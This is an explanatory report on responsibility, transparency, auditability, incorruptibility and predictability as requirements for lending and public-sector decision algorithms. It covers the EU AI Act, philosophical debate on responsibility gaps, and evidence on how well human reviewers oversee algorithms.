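# Responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility and predictability as requirements for decision algorithms

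## The five requirements and the systems they apply to

Banks, employers and public agencies use algorithms to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. When people made these decisions without algorithms, law and custom set requirements for how they did it. Responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility and predictability are five of those requirements, applied to algorithms. Roughly, they mean that someone answers for the decision, that people can find out how it was made, that an outsider can check it against a standard, that nobody can manipulate it for private ends, and that the people subject to it can predict the outcome.

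The five requirements come from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2014), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook. Bostrom was then a philosopher at Oxford, and Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A draft was already circulating around 2011, so the argument is older than most of the software people now apply it to.

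### The mortgage case

The chapter opens with an imagined lawsuit against a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm (one that works out its own rules from past data) to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant alleges racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm never receives the applicant's race. But the approval rate for black applicants has been dropping steadily, and in a test with ten genuine applicants whom a separate human panel judged equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

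How easily an investigator can find the cause depends on the kind of algorithm. If it is a complicated neural network, or was produced by simulated evolution, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may prove nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, race enters the decision. A decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of explicit questions, is much easier to inspect. An auditor who reads one might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in poor areas. The address would be a proxy, an input that stands in for a characteristic the system is not given. Suppose past borrowers from certain districts defaulted more often, and most residents of those districts are black. An algorithm given only addresses will then give lower scores to applicants from those districts, and so to most black applicants, which makes the bank wrong about the result even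 though it described the inputs truthfully.

A tree with thousands of branches is no easier to follow than many networks, so the contrast between the two is a little overstated. The ten-applicant test also works on either, because it doesn't require looking inside the algorithm. If five of the ten applicants were white, five were approved and race made no difference, approvals would split exactly along racial lines, in either direction, by chance once in 126 times. An outsider can therefore have fairly good evidence of discrimination without knowing its cause, which is one reason to treat auditability and transparency as separate properties.

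Bostrom and Yudkowsky claim that when an algorithm, such as a piece of bank software, takes on cognitive work with a social side that people used to do, it "inherits the social requirements". This assumes that the requirements belong to the task, whoever or whatever performs it. They see no new ethical problem in most machine design. For them, keeping a robot arm from crushing people is no more morally fraught than making a sofa flame-retardant.

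The five requirements may apply to algorithms unchanged, while most of the ways of meeting them do not. A court can question a loan officer under oath, and a bank can dismiss one, but neither measure works on a formula. On the other hand, it is easy to test software on ten thousand made-up applicants in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a loan officer.

### What the chapter offers on each property

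Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't define any of the five requirements exactly. They give an example or an analogy for most of them, and the examples are narrower than the terms they illustrate.

For transparency, they describe a seemingly excellent loan application that no bank in the world will approve, where nobody knows why and "nobody can find out even in principle". Perhaps the applicant has a first name common among people who don't repay loans. Taken literally, this is a weak requirement. A system would meet it if some expert with enough time and full access could reconstruct the reason, even if the applicant never heard it.

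Bostrom and Yudkowsky base their case for predictability on *stare decisis*, the legal principle that binds judges to follow past decisions where possible. An engineer may find this baffling, since it ties the future to the past while methods keep improving. But people write contracts expecting courts to enforce them in a known way, and on this view a legal system exists largely to give citizens a stable setting for planning their own lives. Algorithms that take over social functions should likewise be predictable "to those they govern". Later in the chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers had to give up predicting individual moves and could be confident only that the moves would tend towards a win. A bank may similarly be sure that its credit model will cut defaults overall but unable to tell any one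 applicant what to expect. The bank's confidence is then of little use to the applicant, who is the person the model governs.

The word "incorruptibility" appears only in the closing list. The example behind it is a vision system that scans airline luggage for weapons, and an adversary who looks for a shape that, placed next to a pistol, stops the system from recognising the pistol. Resistance to such manipulation is an everyday criterion in information security, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky complain that machine learning journals of the time paid it little attention. In ordinary speech, though, an incorruptible official is one who takes no bribes and does no favours. The passage doesn't discuss corruption by insiders, such as a bank manager who quietly loosens the criteria for friends.

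"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" is more concrete about responsibility, asking whether the programmers or the users take the blame when an AI system fails. Officials already avoid blame by following procedures that spread responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable, and a disinterested machine's verdict could protect them even better. Letting officials overrule the machine may not help much, because an official who overrules it and turns out to be wrong takes the blame personally, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the machine. Officials who care about their careers will therefore tend to follow the recommendation even when in doubt. The paper bases this argument on incentives and offers no data for it.

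Auditability receives the least discussion of the five requirements. It has no example of its own and comes up only when an auditor inspects the decision tree and finds that it uses addresses. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not say what records or access the auditor would need, or what standard the audit would apply.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also list a sixth requirement, a tendency "to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration". It covers something the other five can miss. A bank could publish its criteria, apply them consistently, keep full records, guard them against tampering and name a responsible manager, and still give wrongly refused applicants no way to get the mistake corrected. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the list a small sample, "by no means exhaustive".

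### Rules, learned models and language models

Decision algorithms fall into three broad types. The oldest is hand-written rules. People decide the criteria and a programmer turns them into code, as when an agency automates the means test in a benefits law. In principle, each line has an author, but a large rule base with many exceptions can become hard for anyone to follow.

Developers build a learned model from past cases with known outcomes, such as 50,000 old loans and whether each was repaid. They choose a type of model with adjustable numbers, and a program changes those numbers until the model's predictions fit the outcomes as closely as possible. Nobody writes the resulting rule. If past discrimination shaped the old outcomes, it will probably shape the numbers too. Some types of model are easier to read than others. A person can understand a weighted sum of three inputs at a glance,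 but a neural network passes its inputs through layers that often contain millions of such sums, and a single number in it usually means nothing by itself.

Language models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text. To use one for loan decisions, a bank would give it the application file with instructions in ordinary language and take the recommendation from its reply. The model has usually been trained by another company, and not specifically for lending. Changing the wording of the file can change the answer.

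### The loan rule

A small invented example makes it easier to see where each property sits. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants as follows, and approves anyone with 6 points or more:

points = 2 × income in units of 10,000 euros − 10 × debt ratio + years at the current address (at most 5)

The debt ratio is the share of income that already goes to repaying debts. This report calls the whole procedure the loan rule. An applicant who earns 40,000 euros a year, has a debt ratio of 0.45 and has lived at the same address for 1 year gets 8 − 4.5 + 1 = 4.5 points, and the bank refuses the loan.

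Anyone can see the bank's priorities from the formula. Each year at an address, up to the fifth, counts as much as 5,000 euros of income or a cut of 0.1 in the debt ratio. An applicant who arrived in the country a year ago gets 1 point from the last term, while a neighbour who has been there five years gets 5. The newcomer would need another 20,000 euros of income to match. So although the rule does not use race or nationality, years at the current address can act as a proxy for being an immigrant, much as the address did in the mortgage case.

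A reader cannot tell from the formula alone whether a committee wrote it or a program fitted it to old loans. Committee members can explain why they gave debt a weight of 10, and they can defend the choice or change it. If a program fitted the formula, the weight is 10 because that value best matched past repayments, and any further explanation has to come from the data.

The formula is only the model, which is one part of a decision system. A decision system is the algorithm together with the data, people and procedures through which it decides about someone. For the loan rule, this includes the credit agency that supplies the debt figure, the clerk who checks the payslips and the manager who may overrule a refusal. The provider, which builds the system or puts it on the market, can be a different organisation from the deployer, which uses it on people. Here the deployer is the bank. The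 affected person is the person the system decides about.

A requirement can hold at one of these levels and fail at another. The loan rule is about as transparent as a model can be, but that doesn't help an applicant whose refusal letter gives no reasons. The rule always gives the same inputs the same score, but applicants still cannot predict the outcome if the bank raises the threshold to 7 whenever money is short. The formula cannot detect a forged income, so the payslip check has to guard against fraud, and the bank has to guard against crooked managers by controlling who may edit the software. If the bank deletes the inputs after each decision, auditors cannot recompute the scores, however simple the arithmetic. Only people and organisations can answer for a decision, so the formula itself cannot meet the responsibility requirement. When a vendor advertises a transparent or auditable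 algorithm, it is worth asking which of these levels the vendor means.

### The EU AI Act

The most comprehensive law in this area is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, which sets duties for providers and deployers according to risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties. They include the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and sorting job applications, and AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as surgical robots. Some other systems have only transparency duties, and the rest have no duties under the Act. The rules for Annex III systems were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, moved them to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August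 2028. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards, which explain how to comply with the Act. Providers who follow these standards are presumed to comply. In October 2026, one such standard existed, on quality management, and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated that month. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only bought itself time.

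Whether the loan rule falls under the Act may depend on how it was made. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a rule fitted to old loans is much more clearly covered than one written by a committee. Under the European Union's amendment, a high-risk system already in use before the new date comes under the rules only once its design changes significantly, so a bank that introduces a scoring model in 2026 and leaves it unchanged could stay outside them for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

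The preamble to the amendment also lists the risks that the high-risk rules address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. These overlap considerably with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's list, which also covers corruption by outsiders but omits corruption by insiders.

Another change is relevant to the bank's defence in the mortgage case. A bank that keeps no record of race cannot compare its approval rates by race, so it cannot check its claim that ignoring race makes its decisions fair. The original Act gave providers of high-risk systems a legal basis to process sensitive personal data, including ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this to deployers, and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. A bank could then keep ethnic origin out of the scoring model and still use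 it separately to test the model for bias.

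## Responsibility: can an algorithm leave nobody to blame?

When a bank uses an algorithm to refuse a loan, several people may be responsible for the refusal, each in a different sense of the word. In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated the different senses with a story about a sea captain who gets drunk and loses his ship. In the ending, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, the captain says that winter storms were responsible. One court finds him criminally responsible for negligence, another finds him legally responsible for the losses, and he is morally responsible for many deaths.

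Hart sorted these uses into four:

- Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position. A captain has to keep the passengers safe.
- Causal responsibility means having brought something about. Storms can have it, and so can a formula.
- Liability responsibility means being open to punishment, blame or a claim for compensation.
- Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand what one is doing and to control it. Most adults have it and small children lack it.

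The senses of responsibility apply to different parties in the case of the applicant whom the loan rule refused with 4.5 points. Suppose the debt ratio of 0.45 was wrong because the credit agency matched its records by name and date of birth, and so added a stranger's car loan to the file. The true ratio was 0.25, which gives 8 − 2.5 + 1 = 6.5 points, enough for the loan. The agency's error therefore caused the refusal. Role responsibility falls on the bank's credit manager, whose job includes checking that decisions rest on accurate data. If a court orders the bank to compensate the applicant, the bank is liable, though perhaps nobody there did anything wrong. All the adults involved have the capacity for responsibility, but the formula doesn't.

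*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. An actor is accountable if it has an enforceable duty to explain and justify itself to a forum, which can question it, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. The forum might be a court, a regulator or a journalist. In the loan case, the bank's complaints officer may have to give the explanation, even if they had never heard of the applicant before. Blame, unlike accountability, requires fault, so the most likely candidate is an executive at the credit agency who knew that the matching mixed up different people and did nothing about it.

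The legal philosopher John Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks Hart paid too much attention to blame and its consequences. For Gardner, the basic kind of responsibility is the ability to answer for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse, even a bad one. The loan rule's arithmetic explains the refusal only as its cause, as a gust of wind explains a fall. Only the people who chose or approved the rule can answer for it in this sense.

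*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to AI systems, keeping role, cause and liability and adding moral responsibility. The claim that algorithms can leave nobody to blame is about moral responsibility. Nobody denies that people cause these systems to exist, or that their builders and users have duties.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to answer although no one meets the conditions for blame. The term comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), whose examples are mostly machines such as lifts and planetary rovers. The argument has three premises:

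1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The makers and users of a system that keeps learning cannot predict or control its particular actions.
3. The system itself cannot bear blame.

It follows that when such an action does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias supports the control premise with examples of ordinary products. We blame a person who burns down a house with a candle, because everybody knows that candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. The manufacturer passes control to the user through an operating manual, written or implied, that sets out how the product will behave. Most philosophers accept something like this premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists a causal connection to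 the outcome and knowledge of the possible consequences among the conditions that most accounts share.

To support the premise about learning, Matthias describes how programmers lose control in stages. They can read and correct every line of a conventional program. A neural network gives them only a matrix of weights, so they have to test it to infer what it has learned. With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, the system may keep learning while in use, so errors are part of how it works. Matthias imagines a lift that learns this way and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a costly meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but not that a particular passenger will avoid a long wait on a particular day.

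Matthias also rejects two possible solutions. Human experts cannot watch every system, since some are too fast and others exist because no expert is available, like a lung cancer test meant for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Society will not give up the systems either, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

The learning premise fits some decision systems much better than others. Once a program has fitted the loan rule to old loans, the weights stay fixed, and the bank can compute any applicant's score before using the rule on anyone. The same holds for a neural network whose weights no longer change: its makers may not understand it, but they can test it on as many cases as they like. But if the bank lets a program refit the rule every night on the latest repayments, the weight on each year at the current address might rise from 1 to 2 within six months. A newcomer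 with one year at an address would then need 40,000 euros more income than a neighbour with five years to get the same score, up from 20,000. Matthias has in mind cases like this, in which nobody at the bank chose the change or knew about it.

### Blame for taking the risk

An obvious reply is that somebody chose to let the rule refit itself without monitoring. The philosophers Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann base their case against a responsibility gap on this point in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook. They compare the user of an autonomous system to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but had known about the risk, weighed it and set off anyway, which they think is enough for responsibility. They say the same of an officer who arms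 a child soldier. Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a military commander who cannot control what an autonomous weapon does still controls the risk of harm, and Peter Königs attributes harms involving AI to the recklessness or malice of developers and users.

Blame also doesn't require that anyone foresaw the harm. On Hart's view of negligence, which Alexander Greenberg discusses in *What Does It Say About Me*, we can answer people who plead that they didn't think by saying that they should have. A bank that never checked how its nightly refitting affected newcomers is in that position.

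Matthias partly anticipated this. In a footnote, he concedes that the lift's manufacturer may be at fault for selling it without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. The second remark is the better one, because not every case has a safer alternative. The epileptic driver could have taken a taxi, and the bank could have limited how far a weight may move without approval, but a clinic without a pathologist has no such option. The designers of the cancer test deliberately made it err towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse, so a patient who gets a false alarm may have nobody to blame.

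That doesn't yet make it a responsibility gap. According to Himmelreich, there is a gap only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible for it. We wouldn't normally blame a careful pathologist for a false alarm over an ambiguous slide, so the patient's case looks like an ordinary accident. That leaves harms that we would blame a person for causing, but of a kind that nobody involved could have foreseen with reasonable care. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that these may create a gap. Such harms are probably rare in lending. Wrong data, proxies and drifting weights are familiar problems, so a bank that says it could not have imagined them isn't very credible.

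### Blaming groups and machines

Even where people are at fault, their faults may seem too small for the harm. *Responsibility Gaps*, Michael Da Silva's (2024) overview of the debate, therefore defines a gap as a case where theories let us assign people less responsibility than we strongly intuit is warranted. One standard example involves no algorithm. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge and nearly 200 people died. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts did not find individuals who were seriously enough at fault to justify penalties in proportion to the harm.

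The philosopher Philip Pettit concludes that in such cases we must hold the company responsible as a group. He also argues from an example about voting, in which a committee of three must decide whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. It will do so only if a majority says yes on each of three issues. Each member votes no on a different issue. All three issues pass by two votes to one, so the pay cut goes ahead, although every member opposed it. An employee who feels wronged cannot easily blame any one member, but can blame the committee. If groups can bear blame, much of the gap disappears for decision systems, because the deployer is nearly always an organisation.

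The usual reason for exempting machines from blame seems to exempt companies too. Matthias says little about why a machine cannot bear blame, but Lauwaert and Oimann argue that blame and punishment make sense only if they can affect the target mentally or physically, and that they cannot affect present machines this way. (They leave the future open, since if a surgeon replaced someone's neurons one by one with equivalent chips, that person might well still feel pain.) But companies don't feel anything either. People who want to blame companies and not software need a different basis, perhaps that a company can take in criticism, change its policies and pay compensation. Christian List suggests treating AI systems like companies if the systems meet the conditions for responsibility, and otherwise making someone else pay for the harm regardless of fault. That payment would compensate the victim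 but still leave nobody to blame.

### Whether a gap is new, and whether it matters

Oimann and Fabio Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025) that the dispute repeats an older one and that technology is not the source of the problem. Before 1962, philosophers mostly assumed that facts about a person, such as having control, settle whether that person is responsible, and that we should hold people responsible accordingly. Peter Strawson then reversed the order, arguing that practices such as resentment and gratitude are what make people responsible. Of the seven writers on the gap whom Oimann and Tollon examined, the two who clearly believe in it both take the older view. That makes sense, because if practices come first, a society can adapt them to a new kind of harm, and there is no fixed list of conditions that everyone could fail to meet. But a society could then seemingly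 make toddlers responsible by resenting them. Followers of Strawson usually answer that the resentment has to be fitting, although it's hard to say when it is fitting without bringing back something like control.

Oimann and Tollon take no position on whether responsibility gaps exist. They criticize the literature for focusing mainly on autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, and for discussing them in general terms rather than examining what particular systems can do. Arguments about lending or welfare therefore have to draw on cases that differ in important ways, such as the time available for review. A bank can take weeks to review a score, when a commander may have only seconds to react to a weapon.

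Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a disaster. Dane Leigh Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes that gaps occur where AI is used but that AI doesn't cause them, and questions whether blame does enough good to be worth protecting. Lauwaert and Oimann argue more narrowly that one purpose of blame is to stop the harm from happening again, and that a programmer who repairs the system may achieve this without anyone being punished. Blame also affirms that the victim matters, but other gestures can do so too, as a funeral does for a dead soldier. A refused loan applicant would probably be satisfied with a corrected debt figure, an apology and the loan. Somebody must have the job of providing these, though, so role responsibility becomes more important when nobody can be blamed.

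John Danaher goes further and argues that a responsibility gap can be welcome. Some choices are tragic because even the right option wrongs somebody, as when an agency has 100 emergency flats for 300 families. Danaher argues that handing such a choice to a machine can spare people the anguish of making it and help to get the right thing done. The argument does not extend to ordinary loan refusals, where the question of what the applicant owes usually has a correct answer. It also faces Bostrom and Yudkowsky's worry about officials who hide behind a machine's decision. An official who is spared the anguish of turning families away has less reason to ask for more flats.

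A further complication is that there may be several gaps. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish these:

| Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to reflect on their own conduct and explain that of others |
| Public accountability | Reasons that the public can obtain for a decision |
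| Active responsibility | Awareness among the people involved of how their actions relate to what the technology does |

Da Silva worries that the shared name could confuse people, because a remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Telling the applicant exactly how the score came about helps the bank with public accountability, but the applicant still has nobody to blame for the stranger's car loan.

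### Nissenbaum's four barriers

A rival diagnosis, older than Matthias's, is that the responsible people exist but are hard to find or hold responsible. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described four barriers to accountability that computers create. The 2022 paper by Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revises the four for machine learning.

The first of them is the problem of many hands. Companies write software in teams that reuse other people's code, their programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may also be faulty. Machine learning involves still more people. One group turns a business problem into a prediction task and picks the data, another chooses and trains the model, and others monitor it in use. Often they start from a general-purpose model trained by an outside company. If the result is biased, the cause may lie with any of them or with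 a combination. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate this with the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. A crew member had left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had fitted no warning lights. On their reading, several people were to blame, and the hard part was working out who was to blame for what. Pettit, by contrast, uses the same disaster as evidence that individual blame falls short.

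Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody is to blame. Which bugs count as unavoidable changes over time, since failing to catch a bug can become negligent once a better testing tool exists. Statistical models have renewed this excuse, because even a good model is sometimes wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. For every 1,000 patients, 60 will get a wrong result, and the developers can describe each error as expected. If the system performs worse than promised, they can call that a bug.

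People can also use the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues find subtler forms of this scapegoating. When journalists reported racial bias in a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts, its maker, Northpointe, replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness conflict and that the tool was unbiased by one of them. Developers may also blame chance. Changing the order of a tumour detector's training examples can noticeably change how well it works, but a person still decides which of the resulting models to release.

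The two diagnoses differ on whether error rates help us assign responsibility. Matthias mentions them to show that they don't, since we can know that 97% of lifts run close to their optimum without knowing who answers for the lift that got stuck. For Cooper and colleagues, the error rate is something people decided to accept. Someone judged that 94% accuracy was good enough, and someone else could have asked for more training data or a second opinion in doubtful cases. These people can be asked to defend the standard, though it may have been sensible and nobody may have been at fault.

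The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for the consequences in their licence terms. Some refuse to let independent auditors examine a system because it is a trade secret. Others blame the user, as has happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot. The user may then become a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest an automated system who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

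The case for the four barriers rests on examples, and neither version measures how often the barriers keep people from being held accountable for harm. Still, in the decision systems that banks, employers and agencies use, responsibility seems more likely to be hidden than absent, because an organisation chooses to introduce such a system, usually has time to test it and can keep records of its decisions. There is also some evidence that the barriers can be overcome. As Cooper and colleagues point out, computer scientists could have dismissed unfair discrimination as a bug or an inherent property of machine learning, but many worked on reducing it instead.

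### Building responsibility in

If the main problem is that responsibility gets lost, organisations can act before any harm occurs. They need to name an owner who has the power to change the outcome, and make sure an outsider can trace each choice back to the people who made it. For the loan rule, the bank might draw up a list like this one.

| Choice | Named owner | Power the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
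| Which old loans to fit the rule to | Head of modelling | Replace the data and refit the rule |
| Where to set the threshold | Head of lending | Raise or lower it |
| Which credit agency to use | Purchasing manager | Demand corrections or change agency |
| Whether the rule refits itself | Head of modelling | Stop it and restore an earlier version |
| Whether a refusal stands | Credit manager | Reopen the case and reverse the refusal |

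The software engineer Ian Sommerville, in *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, recommends mapping who is responsible for what because a map exposes three kinds of fault. A duty may have no owner, for example if each department at the bank assumes another checks the agency's figures. It may have the wrong owner, such as a branch clerk who must defend refusals but cannot alter a score. Or one person may have too many duties, such as a credit manager who is supposed to review 400 refusals a day and so cannot provide real human oversight.

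Naming an owner does not make that person blameworthy. Da Silva reports a dilemma from Maximilian Kiener about chief executives who offer to take the blame for a harm. If they weren't at fault, there is no blame for them to accept, and if they were, there was never a responsibility gap. But an owner can take on in advance the duty to answer for harms and put them right. Robert Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, argues that many roles already work like this. Parents, for example, have to make sure their children are fed, and trying isn't enough. Similarly, a credit manager could be responsible for getting the wrongly refused applicant a correct decision, whoever caused the error.

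To explain the refusal, the manager has to be able to trace how it was made. The bank would need to have kept the score of 4.5, the version of the rule that produced it, the debt ratio of 0.45 and the date on which the agency supplied that ratio. The agency would need a record of which loans it included in the ratio and how it matched them to the applicant. The manager could then trace the decision to whoever approved matching by name and date of birth, and to whoever at the bank signed a contract that gave applicants no chance to check the result. This is impossible if a supplier keeps its records secret, so the bank has to secure access to them when it signs the contract.

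## Responsibility in practice: human reviewers, liability law and court cases

Organisations usually make somebody responsible for an algorithm's decisions by having a person approve them. A bank that uses the loan rule might require its credit manager to sign every refusal and allow the manager to reverse it. The reviewer is meant to catch the algorithm's mistakes and to answer for any that get through. The evidence on how well reviewers catch mistakes is fairly discouraging. This also weakens the case for holding them responsible, because it seems unfair to blame reviewers for missing errors that most people in their position would miss.

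### Do reviewers catch errors?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight. Twenty of them restrict decisions a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people can't do the checking the policies assign to them. Second, because policymakers assume people can do it, the policies make it easier to adopt bad algorithms and to blame front-line staff for the results.

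Much of the evidence for the first flaw concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less. People fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Explaining the algorithm's output sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more.

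American judges tend to make the opposite mistake, often overruling an algorithm that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. They also tend to be harsher on black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Green calls these overrides detrimental. The extra detentions alone don't prove that, since a judge may know something the score leaves out, but the racial difference is much harder to defend. If both mistakes are common, a bank that teaches its managers to distrust the loan rule could replace one mistake with the other.

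Suppose, for illustration, that the bank refuses 1,000 applicants a month and 40 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer who spots half of the wrong refusals corrects 20 and leaves 20. If the same reviewer also reverses 5% of the 960 correct refusals, the bank makes 48 loans that it shouldn't, and errors rise from 40 to 68. At that catch rate, the review reduces errors only if the reviewer reverses fewer than about 2% of the correct refusals. The bank may still want the review if a wrong refusal is worse than a bad loan. But the more accurate the algorithm, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. Green similarly argues that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the staff to check the predictions.

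Some results are more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an evaluation found that child welfare staff overrode many of the errors of a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. The problem may therefore be deference to advice in general, which would be just as serious for a manager who gets advice on every file.

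Reviewers also can't see some errors, however careful they are. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that American health services used to pick out patients who needed extra care. The model used the cost of a patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients had cost less than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A nurse who checked one file at a time would have seen plausible scores, because the error shows up only when somebody compares large groups of patients.

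### Responsibility without a choice

Faas, Uth and colleagues studied whether reviewers feel responsible when software limits what they can do (*Don't blame me*, 2026). They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short videos in which the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and after each had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or only one. The right action remained available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one.

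Participants with a single available action chose correctly more often and decided faster than those with more. They also felt less well informed, less responsible for a crash and less like its cause. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly between two, four and six actions. Blocking options therefore improved performance only when it left no choice, and Faas and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to require a human in such cases. Rejecting every action couldn't have saved the drone, and participants did so in under 2% of decisions overall and only about 3% when they had a single option.

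Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible as long as they have a meaningful choice. In the last round, no action could have prevented the crash, yet participants with several options still felt more responsible for it. This suggests that options that make no difference can make people feel almost as responsible as meaningful ones, but these participants had also made more mistakes in the first nine rounds and may have had those in mind when they answered. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the restrictions changed how responsible people thought the AI was. The abstract reports no change, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. The participants were online volunteers with little experience of drones, so professional reviewers may react differently.

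### The moral crumple zone

Reviewers may also become moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they could hardly have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without a speed reading, so it handed control to the pilots and switched off the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, probably in panic, and the aircraft stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected its own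 readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but whenever a pilot did this, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

American news coverage concentrated on the pilots, who had made a serious mistake. Elish objects that it largely left out other people's contributions. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. The designers had built the controls so that neither pilot could feel what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice at flying by hand. Yet the autopilot had worked by the standards of its certification, which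 required only that it give the pilots enough time to take over.

The human operator does not always get the blame for an accident with a machine. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. By the time newspapers reported the overdoses, months of investigation had traced them to the software, and the newspapers blamed the computer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. We cannot estimate how common they are from a few well-known cases.

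Green describes a case closer to the decision systems that agencies use, in which Detroit police wrongly arrested a black man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The vendors blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition hadn't failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief and the vendors had decided to give them such a system.

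### Conditions for useful oversight

Defenders of human oversight can reply that nobody could do the job well under the conditions many reviewers face. Reviewers need time, information beyond the algorithm's score, the authority to change the outcome, and an employer that doesn't penalize them for overruling the algorithm. The credit manager with 400 refusals a day has 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, which is too little time to phone the credit agency. A manager who sees only the score of 4.5 can't discover that the applicant's file contains a stranger's car loan, but might notice the wrong name if shown the loan agreement.

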